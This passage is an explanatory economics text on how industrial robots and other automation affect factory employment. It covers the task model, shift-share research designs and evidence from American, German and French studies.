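Output per worker can rise without any new machines, as it did in the hypothetical furniture industry, so measuring how many jobs machines took over requires a definition of automation that does not depend on output per worker. Economists usually define automation as the use of machines or software for tasks that workers did before. Its effect on employment depends on how many tasks it takes over from workers and how much cheaper it makes production.

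### The task model

Making a car door takes many tasks, such as pressing the sheet, welding the frame, painting it, fitting the lock and checking the result. *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) models the American economy as industries that each carry out a set of tasks like these, arranged on a line from 0 to 1. Robots are technically able to do the tasks below a certain threshold, and firms use them for those tasks if they cost less than workers for the same work. Only people can do the tasks above the threshold. Every unit of output needs all the tasks in fixed proportions, so a factory can't make up for missing welds with extra paint.

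Automation raises the threshold. If it moves from 0.30 to 0.32, robots take over 2% of all tasks, and the workers' part shrinks from 70% to 68%, a fall of about 2.9%. At unchanged output the industry needs 2.9% fewer workers. But output does not stay unchanged, because production has become cheaper. Simplified, and with every term in per cent, the model's equation for labour demand is:

*change in an industry's jobs = −(tasks newly automated ÷ tasks workers did before) + 1.5 × growth in total output + 1.5 × fall in the price of the industry's goods*

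Both multipliers follow from the values Acemoglu and Restrepo choose. They assume that the tasks account for 67% of production costs, with buildings and other equipment making up the rest, and that buyers switch between the goods of different industries with an elasticity of 1. A higher elasticity would make the multiplier on the price larger.

The term with the minus sign is the displacement effect, which always reduces employment. The productivity effect comes from growth in total output. Cheaper production makes the whole economy richer, so every industry needs more people for the tasks that machines can't do. The composition effect comes from the fall in price, which leads buyers to switch to the industry whose goods have become cheaper. This shifts jobs between industries, and across the economy it cancels out if all industries are equally labour-intensive.

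Suppose workers do all the tasks in an industry until robots that are 30% cheaper take over 2% of them. Displacement removes 2% of the industry's jobs. With wages and other costs unchanged, the industry's price falls by about 0.4% (67% of 30% of 2%), and the composition effect restores 0.6% of the jobs. If the industry makes up a twentieth of the economy, total output rises at first by only 0.02%, which adds another 0.03%. The industry ends up with about 1.4% fewer workers.

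### A plant with ten tasks

Suppose, for example, that a plant employs 100 people to make 10,000 tables a year. The work is split into ten equal tasks with ten people on each, and each person earns $50,000 a year. For simplicity, assume that wages are the plant's only cost and that it passes every saving on to its customers, so a table sells for $500.

Machines now take over two of the tasks, so 80 workers can make the same 10,000 tables, and output per worker rises from 100 tables to 125. To keep all 100 workers, the plant must sell 12,500 tables, or 25% more. Whether it can sell that many depends on how far the price falls, which in turn depends on how much less the machines cost than the 20 workers they replace, who cost $1 million a year.

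| Machines cheaper than the workers by | Fall in the price of a table | Jobs left if the price elasticity of demand is 0.5 | Jobs left if it is 1.5 | Elasticity needed to keep 100 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 80 | 81 | 22 |
| 30% | 6% | 82 | 88 | 3.6 |
| 80% | 16% | 87 | 104 | 1.3 |
| 100% (free) | 20% | 89 | 112 | 1 |

A machine that is 5% cheaper than the workers it replaces saves the plant $50,000 a year and eliminates 20 jobs. This lowers the price of a table from $500 to $495, which will increase sales very little. Even free machines would preserve employment only if the price elasticity of demand were at least 1. Including the cost of timber, varnish and rent would make the percentage price cuts smaller still. Machines that are only slightly cheaper than workers therefore do the most harm to employment, while very cheap ones can add jobs.

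Output per worker rises by 25% in every row of the table, but total factor productivity, which also counts machines as an input, rises by only 1% in the top row and by 25% in the bottom one. The productivity argument in the previous section assumed that a 25% gain in output per worker makes a product 20% cheaper, because it left out the cost of achieving the gain. A country could therefore have fast growth in output per factory worker and lose many factory jobs while prices fall only a little.

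The 30% row is close to what Acemoglu and Restrepo assume for real robots, based on industry surveys. They also assume that a robot does the work of three people in the tasks it takes over. With their values, an automating industry in their model loses jobs relative to others if the elasticity of substitution between industries is below about 4.5. They use an elasticity of 1, well below that limit.

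A single plant faces much more elastic demand than an industry does. Acemoglu and Restrepo use an elasticity of 5 for the same kind of good from different places. With that figure, the plant in the 30% row would sell 36% more tables and employ 109 people, by taking customers from plants that did not automate. Once those plants buy the same machines, the price advantage disappears. Firms that install machines can grow while their industry loses workers, so comparing firms with and without machines is a poor guide to total employment in the industry.

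In the model, automation adds jobs nationally only if its cost saving exceeds a break-even level. Without trade between areas, and ignoring a small effect of higher incomes on people's willingness to work, the break-even is about 33% if suppliers can provide any number of robots at a constant price. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume a saving of 30%, just below this level, so the national job loss would be slight. However, they infer from American data that robots become more expensive as firms install more of them. About two-thirds of a robot's cost goes to integrators, the local specialist firms that install, program and maintain it, and their capacity is limited. Including this rising price raises the break-even to about 63%, so the model's national job loss depends a good deal on how scarce integrators are.

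### New tasks

Automation also comes with new tasks, such as programming the robots, repairing them and planning the work around them. If the table plant takes on one new task that needs ten people, it employs 90 instead of 80, and sales must grow by only 11% to restore the original 100 jobs.

New tasks probably explain much of why machines have not left most people without work. Acemoglu and Restrepo recall that Keynes forecast "technological unemployment" around 1930 and that Wassily Leontief later doubted that new industries could employ everyone who wanted a job. Neither prediction has come true. But Acemoglu and Restrepo's 2020 equation has no term for new tasks. They mention in a footnote that new tasks may respond to changes in wages and other costs, a subject they develop in earlier work.

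The new tasks may not make up for the jobs factory workers lose. Many of the new jobs are with integrators and software firms, which the statistics may well count outside manufacturing, as with the maintenance technician in the first section. They also tend to require more schooling, so when a plant replaces 20 assemblers and hires ten programmers, the new jobs don't go to the assemblers.

### Changes that look like automation

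Several other changes raise measured output per worker, or remove factory jobs, without any machine taking over a worker's task.

| Change | Measured output per worker | Who takes over the workers' tasks? |
|---|---|---|
| Machines take over two of ten tasks | rises by 25% | machines |
| The same operator gets a faster machine | rises | nobody |
| The same production line makes a better chip | rises | nobody |
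| The least productive plant closes | rises for the industry, not in the surviving plants | rival plants, perhaps abroad |
| Two of ten tasks move abroad | rises slightly, or a lot if those tasks added little value | foreign workers |

A sewing machine that runs twice as fast still needs someone to guide the cloth, so the threshold between machines' tasks and workers' tasks does not move. The effect on jobs depends on how much more clothing people buy, as in the previous section. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, additional ordinary equipment, a general rise in an industry's productivity, and better robots for tasks that robots already do all raise total employment and wages, though a single industry can still shrink if its buyers don't want much more of its product. Replacing an old welding robot with a faster one is not automation in this sense, because no worker was doing the welding.

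Automation and productivity growth are harder to tell apart in practice than in the model. Suppose a weaver used to mind four looms and now minds eight because the new ones stop by themselves when a thread breaks. The new loom is just a better tool if minding a loom counts as one task, but it is automation if watching for broken threads counts as a separate task. The available data usually determine how finely economists divide the work.

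The better chip counts as more output because statisticians adjust for quality, as they did with the computers in the previous section. The same people still do the same work on the production line.

A plant closure is harder to tell apart from automation, even by looking beyond output per worker. Automation always lowers the labour share, the part of value added that goes to workers, in the industry where it happens, but closing a labour-intensive plant can lower it too. If everyone in the invented furniture industry earned $40,000, wages would have fallen from 40% of value added to about 27% when the handwork plant closed, because the industry lost its more labour-intensive plant. Output is a better clue. It fell by a quarter in that example, whereas automation should increase it. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that between 1992 and 2007 value added rose by 2% to 4% a year in the three American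 manufacturing industries that adopted the most robots, while industries that adopted more robots reduced employment relative to others. Value added shrank in textiles and in paper and printing, which adopted few robots.

Moving tasks abroad displaces workers, as automation does. If the table plant pays a foreign supplier $950,000 a year to do two tasks, the same 20 people lose their jobs and the plant saves the same $50,000 as it would with machines. But the payment to the supplier is a purchase, so value added falls to $4.05 million, and value added per worker rises by only about 1%, from $50,000 to $50,625. Had the plant bought machines instead, value added at the original prices would have stayed at $5 million, or $62,500 for each remaining worker. In practice, firms tend to send abroad the steps that add the least value per worker, so the average for the remaining workers rises by more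 than in this example.

Acemoglu and Restrepo tested whether robots affect workers differently from other investment. They compared 722 commuting zones, groups of US counties within which most people both live and work, and controlled for local exposure to growth in all capital, in computer and software capital, and in value added. The negative association between robots and employment hardly changed. The other measures were, if anything, associated with higher employment and wages. This supports the distinction between displacing workers and equipping them, but the test is rough because the measures cover only 19 broad industries and computer capital includes both software that replaces clerks and software that helps engineers.

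### What industrial robots are, and how many there are

Studies of automation need consistent counts of a machine across many countries, and industrial robots fit best. The International Federation of Robotics (2026), the industry's trade association, follows the International Organization for Standardization in defining an industrial robot as an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator programmable in three or more axes". It is usually a mechanical arm that can be reprogrammed and fitted with a new tool to switch between jobs such as welding and stacking boxes. Acemoglu and Restrepo point out that looms, lifts, cranes and conveyor belts do not count, because they have a single purpose, can't be reprogrammed for other work or need a human operator. In their data, the average price of a robot ranged from about $44,000 to $88,000 depending on the industry.

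Car makers had by far the most robots in those data, at 38%, followed by electronics (15%), plastics and chemicals (10%) and metal products (7%). These shares are approximate because suppliers had not assigned about 30% of the robots to any industry, and Acemoglu and Restrepo distributed those in proportion to the rest. The car industry still leads in the United States, where it accounted for 13,500 of the 38,000 robots installed in 2025, according to preliminary figures in the International Federation of Robotics' *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026). In China, electronics factories installed the most that year, 96,400, compared with 78,900 in the car industry and 78,700 in metal and machinery, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026).

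Factories worldwide had 4.66 million industrial robots in use in 2024. *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (International Federation of Robotics, September 2026) puts the number for 2025 at 5 million, more than twice as many as seven years earlier. China had 2,027,000 in 2024 (International Federation of Robotics, *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots*, 2025), and Japan had 450,500, according to a release on the German press service Presseportal. China's 2025 installations would raise its total to at most 2.4 million, before subtracting scrapped robots, so China may now have nearly half of the world's industrial robots.

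| | Robots installed in 2025 | Robots in use per 10,000 factory workers, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | 193 |
| United States | almost 38,500 | 323 |
| Japan | 36,219 | 452 |
| South Korea | 30,000 | 1,066 |
| Germany | under 25,000 | 469 |
| World | over 600,000 | 152 |

The right-hand column, which the federation calls robot density, comes from Interempresas' *La densidad de robots es mayor en Corea del Sur*. South Korea has more than one robot for every ten factory workers. Singapore is second at 873, and Evertiq's *Bara fyra länder har mer robotiserad industri än Sverige* (2026) puts Sweden fifth at 392. China has the most robots of any country but ranks only 19th because its factory workforce is also very large.

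Robot density is the number of robots per 10,000 factory workers, so it depends on an accurate count of those workers. The International Federation of Robotics' *Global Robot Density in Factories Doubled in Seven Years* (2024) ranked China third in the world for 2023. The federation has since adopted newer Chinese employment data, and China's current rank is based on a national economic census. The published world average was 162 for 2023, 132 for 2024 in the federation's *Robot density surges in Europe, Asia and Americas*, and 152 for 2025. Factories did not scrap a fifth of their robots in 2024, so these three figures do not show a trend. The latest world average is also probably too high. Five million robots at 152 per 10,000 workers imply about 330 million factory workers, whereas Ait Ali and Dadush counted 466 million in 2014. Density also rises when a country loses factory workers,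 even if it installs no new robots.

The federation expects robot installations to grow from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029, though it represents robot makers, so its forecasts deserve some scepticism. It argues that artificial intelligence, machine vision and better sensors are increasing what robots can do, and that easier programming makes them cheaper to install. In the task model, new abilities raise the threshold and displace workers, while cheaper installation increases the saving and so strengthens the productivity effect.

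Firms sometimes install robots because they are short of workers, not to replace the ones they have. Acemoglu and Restrepo argue in related work that countries with rapidly ageing populations, among them Germany, Japan and South Korea, adopt more robots because middle-aged production workers are scarce. A robot that takes over a retiring welder's tasks displaces labour in the model's sense without putting anyone out of work.

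### What a count of robots leaves out

Robots are only one kind of automation. A packing machine that only fills cartons can replace ten packers without being counted as a robot. So can a computer-controlled lathe replace workers, as can software that schedules production and does the work of planning staff. The federation counts professional service robots separately. Customers bought almost 250,000 of them in 2025, most often for transport and logistics, where former factory workers might otherwise find work.

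American employers added about 120,000 industrial robots between 1993 and 2007. If each does the work of three people, they do the work of roughly 360,000. American factories lost 3.4 million jobs between 2000 and 2007 alone, almost ten times as many. Robots can also eliminate jobs indirectly, since laid-off workers spend less in local shops, but the gap is too wide for robots alone to be the main explanation. Either automation explains a modest part of the loss or other machines did most of the automating, and counting robots isn't enough to tell which.

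Counting only robots can bias a study in either direction. If car plants bought other labour-saving equipment at the same time as their robots, a researcher will attribute the combined effect to the robots. The same researcher will classify a textile mill that has automatic looms but no robots as unautomated.

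## How studies separate the effect of robots or imports from everything else

National totals can't show how many factory jobs a country would have had without robots or Chinese imports, so most of the evidence comes from comparing regions within a country. Robots went mainly into a few industries, Chinese imports competed mostly with others, and industries cluster geographically. A region that specialised in cars therefore got far more robots than one that specialised in paper.

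### The exposure measure

An area's exposure is the average of the changes in all industries, weighted by each industry's share of local jobs in a base year:

*X = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₙgₙ*

Here w₁ is the share of local jobs in industry 1, g₁ is the later change in that industry nationwide, and so on for all n industries. The change can be robots added per thousand workers or growth in imports per worker. Economists call X a shift-share measure, or a Bartik measure after Timothy Bartik, who used one in a 1991 book on local economic development. Barreto, Hijzen and colleagues use the same measure for 14 countries in the OECD's *Employment Outlook 2026*, with growth in imports from China and from Central and Eastern Europe as the change.

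Researchers then fit one line through all the areas:

*change in an area's employment rate = a + b × X + controls + other local influences*

The coefficient b is the effect of one unit of exposure, and a is the change common to all areas. The controls are characteristics, such as age, schooling and the initial size of the factory sector, that might put areas on different paths regardless of exposure.

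Suppose town A has 40% of its jobs in an industry that gains five robots per thousand workers, town B has 10%, and no other industry gains any. Their exposures are 2.0 (0.40 × 5) and 0.5 (0.10 × 5), a gap of 1.5. If each additional robot per thousand workers lowers the employment rate by 0.4 percentage points (b = −0.4), A's rate falls by 0.6 points more than B's (1.5 × 0.4), or 300 jobs in a town of 50,000 people. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's data, Pittsburgh's exposure is higher than Omaha's by about one robot per thousand workers, and Detroit's is higher than West Palm Beach's by about nine.

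Acemoglu and Restrepo also subtract the robots an industry would have added just by growing. If an industry starts with 10 robots per thousand workers, raises its output by 20% and ends up with 15, they count three new robots per thousand workers rather than five, because the other two only kept pace with output. This adjustment brings the measure closer to automation defined as machines taking over new tasks, but it makes little difference because most industries had few robots in 1993.

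The measure assumes that each industry changed in the same way everywhere. Nobody has counts of robots by commuting zone, so a car plant with no robots gets the same figure as a fully automated one. Acemoglu and Restrepo could check this assumption only indirectly, by showing that more exposed zones have more robot integrators.

Studies can distinguish the effects of robots from those of Chinese imports partly because manufacturing industries that adopted more robots tended to have less growth in Chinese imports (the correlation is −0.39). When Acemoglu and Restrepo controlled for exposure to Chinese imports and the share of routine jobs, their estimate for robots changed only from −0.43 to −0.45.

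### Why researchers use other countries' robots and imports

American industries may buy robots for reasons that also affect jobs directly. Strong unions might raise wages in the car industry, which would encourage car makers both to automate and to cut staff. A recession in Detroit could also change both local hiring and robot purchases. Imports pose a similar problem, because Americans might buy more Chinese furniture when American furniture makers are already failing.

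To get around this, economists use an instrumental variable, which shifts the cause being studied and affects the outcome only through that cause. Acemoglu and Restrepo calculate exposure from robot adoption in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden, which were ahead of the United States in robotics. They also use each zone's industry mix in 1970, so that job losses in the 1980s can't distort the shares. In a 2013 study of Chinese competition, Autor, Dorn and Hanson used China's exports to other high-income countries. *Shift-Share Designs in Political Science* (2026) contrasts this approach with the classic Bartik approach, which compares a region with the national average and so doesn't remove influences specific to the country.

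Zones with one more unit of European robot exposure had a 0.45-point larger fall in their employment rate, and their American exposure was 1.15 units higher. Dividing −0.45 by 1.15 gives −0.39 points per unit of American exposure.

The result can be read as an effect of robots only if the industries that automated in Europe also automated in the United States, which the data confirm. European adoption must also be unrelated to anything else that changed jobs in the exposed American areas, and no test can fully establish that. For example, if demand for a product had collapsed in both places while its makers were installing robots, the method would wrongly attribute the resulting job losses to robots. This is unlikely, because value added grew in the most robot-intensive industries. It is harder to rule out the effect of other labour-saving machines that spread through the same industries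 in both places.

Researchers can partly check for other causes by looking at earlier trends. If the areas that later got robots were already losing jobs before 1990, something else was probably at work. Acemoglu and Restrepo found practically no relationship between exposure to robots after 1993 and the change in employment rates from 1970 to 1990 (0.006 points per unit of exposure, with a standard error of 0.07). When every zone counts equally regardless of population, the estimate for the earlier period is −0.22, about two-fifths of the later effect, though too imprecise to distinguish from zero. This check cannot detect a separate shock that began at the same time as the robots.

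### Why a local effect is not a national one

Even a flawless comparison of towns A and B shows only that A did worse than B. The same 0.6-point gap could occur with very different combined outcomes for the two towns, as in this example with towns of equal size.

| What robots do besides the local effect | Town A | Town B | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.8 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| Cheaper goods add 0.5 points everywhere | −0.3 | +0.3 | 0 |
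| Lost spending removes 0.4 points everywhere | −1.2 | −0.6 | −0.9 |

In all three rows b is −0.4. The part of the effect common to both towns is included in a, along with the effects of recessions, interest rates and everything else that affected the whole country. More data can't separate them, because the national effects reached every area in the sample.

Estimates also depend on which outcome a study measures. An employment rate leaves out people who move away, because they are no longer counted among the employed or in the population. In one of Acemoglu and Restrepo's specifications, an extra robot per thousand workers reduces the number of jobs in a zone by 2%, and a quarter of that reduction comes from a smaller population.

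### From local to national figures

Applying the local estimate to the 120,000 robots added between 1993 and 2007 gives roughly 756,000 lost jobs, or about six per robot. This is the national total only if robots have no effect outside the areas that install them, as in the top row of the table. Acemoglu and Restrepo's own national estimate, which comes from a model, is 400,000 lost jobs, or 3.3 per robot.

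In the model, commuting zones buy goods from one another and share the country's profits. When a plant in Detroit installs robots, families in Omaha pay less for cars and receive some of the extra profit, and they spend part of that money on local services. Acemoglu and Restrepo take most of the model's numbers from other research. The two exceptions are how strongly people's willingness to work responds to pay and how quickly robots become more expensive as an area installs more of them. They choose these two so that the model reproduces their local estimates for jobs and wages. They can then calculate what happens when all areas adopt robots at once.

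One useful check on the model is that it implies a 136% increase in the use of robots, close to the 139% that actually occurred. The national result also changes little when Acemoglu and Restrepo vary the borrowed numbers within reasonable limits. But varying the numbers doesn't test the model's structure, such as the assumption that nobody moves from one area to another. Acemoglu and Restrepo advise more caution about the national figures than the local ones.

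National figures for trade differ for similar reasons. *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) explains that models of the China trade shock differ in how easily workers move between areas and whether people who lose their jobs stay out of work. If workers move quickly and soon find new jobs, even a severe local loss barely changes the national total. If they stay put and many stop working, the same local estimate implies a lasting national loss. Some models also let the trade deficit respond, which changes the number of factory jobs lost. The paper's own evidence, which runs to 2019, favours models with little movement and long spells without work.

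### Which comparison the estimate rests on

Town A may differ from town B in many ways besides its industries, and econometricians have identified two sets of conditions under which these differences don't bias the estimate. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Sorkin and Swift, in a 2018 working paper, base the comparison on industry shares, which requires a town's industry mix to be as good as random. Car towns, for example, would have to have fared like other towns if car makers had bought no robots. They also showed how to calculate each industry's weight in the final estimate.

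In the robot study, the car industry has between 50% and 90% of the weight, depending on the specification, so the estimate is largely a comparison of car-making areas with the rest of the country. This is a weakness, because any other misfortune that struck those areas at the time could affect the estimate. Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledge this and split exposure into robots in the car industry and robots in all other industries. The effects are −0.46 and −0.37, a difference small enough to be due to chance. This is good evidence that the effect is not confined to the car industry, although the estimate for other industries is less precise.

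Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel (2018), in *Quasi-Experimental Shift-Share Research Designs*, base the comparison on each industry's change in robots or imports instead. They proved that the estimate from areas is numerically identical to one from industries. The industry estimate averages the job changes of all areas for each industry, giving the most weight to areas where the industry is large, and then compares industries with large and small changes in robots or imports. Areas can therefore differ in other ways, provided that the industries with the largest changes were not concentrated in places that were declining for other reasons. The method also needs many industries, with none of them dominant.

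Borusyak and colleagues consider this the better justification for studies of Chinese imports, because an unobserved industry trend such as automation reaches towns through the same industry shares and so breaks the condition on shares. They tested it on Autor, Dorn and Hanson's data and found support. *A Practical Guide to Shift-Share Instruments* (Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel, 2025) presents the two approaches as separate routes, so a researcher needs only one to be credible. The import study covers almost 400 industries, while the robot study covers 19, one of them dominant. The robot study therefore has to rely more on comparing car towns with other towns and on checking earlier trends.

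### Margins of error

Adão, Kolesár and Morales (2018), in *Shift-Share Designs*, showed that the usual margins of error are much too narrow. They gave each of 396 manufacturing industries a random number in place of a real change in imports, and combined these numbers with the actual industry shares of 722 commuting zones. They then tested whether this meaningless exposure had affected jobs and wages between 2000 and 2007, and repeated the exercise 30,000 times. A sound test at the 5% level would detect an effect about 5% of the time, but the usual tests did so between 16% and 55% of the time.

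Areas with similar industries share more than their exposure to robots or imports. Two furniture towns a thousand miles apart both suffer when fashions change or timber becomes expensive, so they are not two independent pieces of evidence. The usual formulas for standard errors allow for such links only between areas in the same state, if at all, while Adão and colleagues' formulas allow for them between areas with similar industries anywhere.

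Applying the two corrections to Autor, Dorn and Hanson's study widened its margins of error by 23% to 66%. The study's estimate for factory jobs was −0.60 percentage points per unit of exposure. The usual range around that estimate was −0.79 to −0.40, and the wider of the two corrected ranges was −1.01 to −0.36. The effect of Chinese imports was still clearly negative, but its size became less certain, mainly because the corrected range included larger losses.

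Ferman (2026) found in *On the Use of Design-Based Simulations* that the random-number test exaggerates the problem. The test uses real job changes, so if imports did cut jobs in similar towns, that effect stays in the data and looks like an unrelated shared shock. In Ferman's version of the test for the import study, the usual method gave false alarms 41% of the time. The rate fell to 32% after Ferman removed the estimated effect of imports, and it was still about 23% with job changes from before the shock. There is therefore still good reason to use the corrected formulas, which work well with so many industries.

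For robots, neither the usual formula nor the corrected ones are clearly reliable. When tested on job changes from before the robots arrived, the usual formula gave false alarms only about 5% of the time, as it should. But Ferman also simulated data in which the true false alarm rate was about 15%, and the test detected the problem in only about half of the cases. The corrected formulas need many industries, and they gave false alarms as much as 55% of the time in the robot study and a Brazilian trade study with 20 industries. This makes it less reassuring that Acemoglu and Restrepo reported no systematic difference in their results when they used a closely related correction.

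### Areas, firms and workers

Besides comparing areas, researchers study the effects of robots and imports by following firms or individual workers. A firm study and a worker study can reach opposite conclusions about the same event and both be right, because one tracks what happens to firms and the other what happens to workers.

| What the study compares | What one can learn from it | What it leaves out |
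|---|---|---|
| Areas with high and low exposure | whether exposed places end up with fewer jobs or lower pay, whoever holds the jobs | effects on the whole country, and the fate of the original workers |
| Firms that install robots and firms that don't | whether adopters grow or shrink compared with their rivals | whether the growth came out of the rivals' sales |
| Workers who began in exposed and unexposed industries | what happened to their jobs and earnings, wherever they went | young people who never got a factory job |

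Suppose a plant closes and 100 people lose their jobs. Over the next ten years, a hospital and a warehouse in the same town hire 100 other people, many of them school-leavers. A comparison of areas would show no lasting loss of jobs, while a study that followed the original 100 workers might find most of them retired, unemployed or earning less. A study of surviving manufacturers would not include the plant.

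Autor and colleagues studied both places and workers by linking census data to individual job records, which let them follow people from the area and industry where they worked in 2000. They could then divide a rise in local jobs into workers who changed industry, people who moved in, and people who took their first job. Barreto and colleagues do much the same for other rich countries, and add the pay and size of the firms that gained or lost workers.

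## What robots have done to factory jobs

In both the United States and Germany, each additional industrial robot has eliminated about two factory jobs in the surrounding area. American areas with many robots also lost jobs in shops and construction, while German ones gained about as many service jobs as their factories lost. Studies of individual firms seem to contradict these findings, because firms that buy robots usually add workers.

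### Industries in 17 countries

*Robots at Work* (2018), by Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels, compares industries in 17 rich countries from 1993 to 2007. An industry may buy robots because it is booming or in trouble, so the paper uses instrumental variables based on the tasks robots do well. For example, an industry that employed many welders and packers before robots arrived had more to gain from them, regardless of how its sales changed later.

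In *Robots at work*, a summary for the research institute IZA, Graetz and Michaels found that robots lowered the prices of goods and added about 0.36 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, a sixth of all productivity growth in the countries they studied. They found no significant fall in total employment, but low-skilled workers' share of employment fell, and there is some evidence of a smaller loss for middle-skilled workers. In terms of the task model, cheaper goods seem to have raised sales enough to make up for the displaced jobs, though the new jobs went to people with more schooling.

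The results are worse for American industries alone. Among 13 manufacturing industries, Acemoglu and Restrepo found that each additional robot per thousand workers was associated with 0.83% lower employment over the same years, and 0.99% lower employment of production workers. The average manufacturing industry gained seven robots per thousand workers, which implies nearly 6% lower employment than in an industry that gained none.

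This association is too large to be the effect of robots alone. A 0.83% fall is about eight workers per thousand for a single robot, whereas Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that a robot does the work of three people. Other changes in the same industries, such as different labour-saving machines or the move of parts production abroad, probably explain some of the difference. Acemoglu and Restrepo treat the industry figures as mostly descriptive and rely on comparing areas.

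### American and German areas

"Robots and Jobs: Evidence from US Labor Markets" compared commuting zones and estimated that each additional robot eliminated about six jobs locally and 3.3 nationally. The national estimate means that one more robot per thousand workers lowers the national employment rate by 0.2 percentage points.

One more unit of robot exposure lowered the local employment rate by 0.45 percentage points, and only about a third of that (0.16 points) came from manufacturing. Most of the rest came from construction, shops and personal services, presumably because people who had lost factory work or taken pay cuts spent less locally. Within manufacturing, the losses were in the industries that use the most robots, such as cars, plastics, metals, electronics and food. Acemoglu and Restrepo found no significant effect in other manufacturing industries.

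Robots mainly hurt workers in routine manual jobs, including machinists, assemblers, welders and people who move materials. No group of occupations clearly gained. Robots lowered men's employment rate by 0.57 percentage points and women's by 0.34. Men lost mostly factory jobs, while women lost more of theirs outside manufacturing. Employment also fell among people with a college degree, possibly because the whole local economy shrank.

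*The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) used nearly the same design on 402 German areas from 1994 to 2014. Its social security records covered almost every private-sector employee and showed who held each job and where that person had worked before. Exposure to robots was highest in Wolfsburg, Dingolfing-Landau and Ingolstadt, where Volkswagen, BMW and Audi have plants.

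Each additional robot per thousand workers lowered factory employment by 0.47% and raised employment elsewhere by 0.72%. Total employment hardly changed. The table converts the results for both countries into jobs per robot. The American split between factory and other jobs is a rough calculation from Acemoglu and Restrepo's figures.

| Local jobs gained or lost per additional robot | United States, 1990–2007 | Germany, 1994–2014 |
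|---|---|---|
| Factories | about −2.2 | −1.7 |
| Other employers | about −4.1 | +2.0 |
| All | about −6.3 | +0.3 |

Dauth and colleagues describe the German displacement effect as about half the size of the American one, but they seem to be comparing German factory jobs with American jobs of every kind. The gap is much smaller when the comparison is limited to factory jobs in both countries, and nearly all of the difference is in jobs outside manufacturing.

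German factories lost about 2.3 routine jobs per robot and gained about 0.6 non-routine ones. Before the robots arrived, factory employment grew faster in the areas that later got many of them than in other areas, so the fall does not simply continue an earlier decline. The displacement was similar for robots in the car industry and elsewhere.

The German estimates are less certain than the usual standard errors suggest. Those errors make the loss of factory jobs clearly different from zero, but with the correction by Adão and colleagues, both that loss and the job gain in other sectors are only about 1.6 times their standard errors. Economists conventionally look for a ratio of about two. The finding that total employment did not fall much is more certain than the exact size of the loss or the gain.

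### Why German services grew

Almost all the new service jobs in Germany were in business services, which include computing, cleaning and security firms that work for other companies. Hotels, restaurants and hairdressers gained very few jobs. The extra demand therefore came from firms rather than from households with more money to spend.

Some of these jobs may not be new, because outsourcing moves jobs from manufacturing to services in the statistics. Dauth and colleagues acknowledge that firms may have outsourced work as they automated. If so, the table overstates both the jobs lost in factories and the jobs gained in services, but the total would be unaffected.

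German areas did not suffer the local slump that American areas did. One explanation, from Dauth and colleagues, is that robots did not cause mass layoffs in Germany, so few households had to cut their spending suddenly. This explanation is persuasive because it fits what happened to the people who already had factory jobs.

Workers who were in manufacturing in 1994 were more likely to still be at the same plant in 2014, and less likely to have moved to another factory, if robots had spread through their local industries. Most of the fall in factory employment came from people who had not been in manufacturing in 1994, especially young people who would otherwise have taken factory jobs but began their careers in services. Young people in areas more exposed to robots also chose university more often and vocational training less often.

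Employers moved workers whose tasks robots had taken over to other tasks in the same plant. Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2018), in *Adjusting to Robots*, an earlier presentation of the study, link this retraining to the legal cost of dismissing people. When dismissals are expensive, a growing firm has reason to retrain a welder instead of firing one. This pattern may not hold for every kind of automation. Dauth and colleagues cite a study by Bessen and co-authors in which older workers in particular became more likely to leave firms that invested in automation in general, not only robots.

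### Firms that grow while their industry shrinks

Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo (2020), in *Competing with Robots*, followed 55,390 French manufacturers from 2010 to 2015. They used a ministry survey, suppliers' client lists, customs records and tax files to identify which firms bought robots. Only 598 did, about 1%, but these firms were large and had 20% of manufacturing employment.

French firms that adopted robots increased their hours of work by 10.9% more than other firms in the same narrow industry and part of the country, allowing for differences in size and productivity in 2010. Their value added grew by about 20% more, while production workers' share of their employment fell by 1.6 percentage points. Taken alone, these figures suggest that robots create factory jobs.

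There are two reasons for doubt. A firm that expects to grow is more likely to buy a robot, so some of the extra hiring would have happened anyway. And a firm whose costs fall can take customers from its rivals, as the table plant did in the ten-task example.

Acemoglu and colleagues tested how a firm's robots affect its rivals by measuring how much each firm's sales overlapped with those of firms that had robots. Of two firms that mainly make plastic parts, one may face more competition from firms with robots because it also sells a lot to a market where many producers have them. When the sales-weighted share of a firm's rivals that had robots rose by 10 percentage points, the firm's hours worked fell by 2.5%.

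When large firms are given more weight than small ones to add up the gains and losses, the adopters' advantage shrinks to 3.5%. Adopters have 20% of the industry's employment, so their growth raises it by 0.7% (20% of 3.5%). The business that firms lose to competitors with robots lowers it by 3.9%. The net loss is 3.2%, or 32 jobs in an industry of 1,000 workers.

Employment can therefore grow at firms that adopt robots while it falls across their industry. The size of the net loss is uncertain because it depends almost entirely on the estimated effect on rivals. Given that estimate's margin of error, the loss could be anywhere from about 0.6% to 7% of employment, with a central estimate of 3.9%. The calculation also leaves out jobs that cheaper goods create in other industries.

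Evidence from Spain, France and Germany fits this account. Koch and co-authors found that Spanish firms created jobs after investing in robots, while their competitors lost output and workers. Aghion and co-authors found in 2019 that robots reduced local employment in France. German worker records show that robots made people more likely to keep a job at their own plant and less likely to find one at another factory.

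Competition between firms does not fully explain how robots affect employment. It predicts that industries with robots lose jobs, because an industry's total includes both the adopters and their rivals. However, Graetz and Michaels found no significant loss of employment overall in the 17 countries they studied. One possible reason is that the adopters' rivals were often abroad. If a Spanish car plant takes sales from an Italian one, Spain gains jobs and Italy loses them, and a study that averages over both countries would find little change.

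French firms that adopt robots may take sales from other French firms, but this also can't explain why service jobs declined in American areas with more robots and grew in German ones. Losing or gaining those sales doesn't directly affect whether a town's shops and cleaning companies hire, which depends on how much laid-off workers cut their spending and which services the growing firms buy.

### Countries with many robots and fewer job losses

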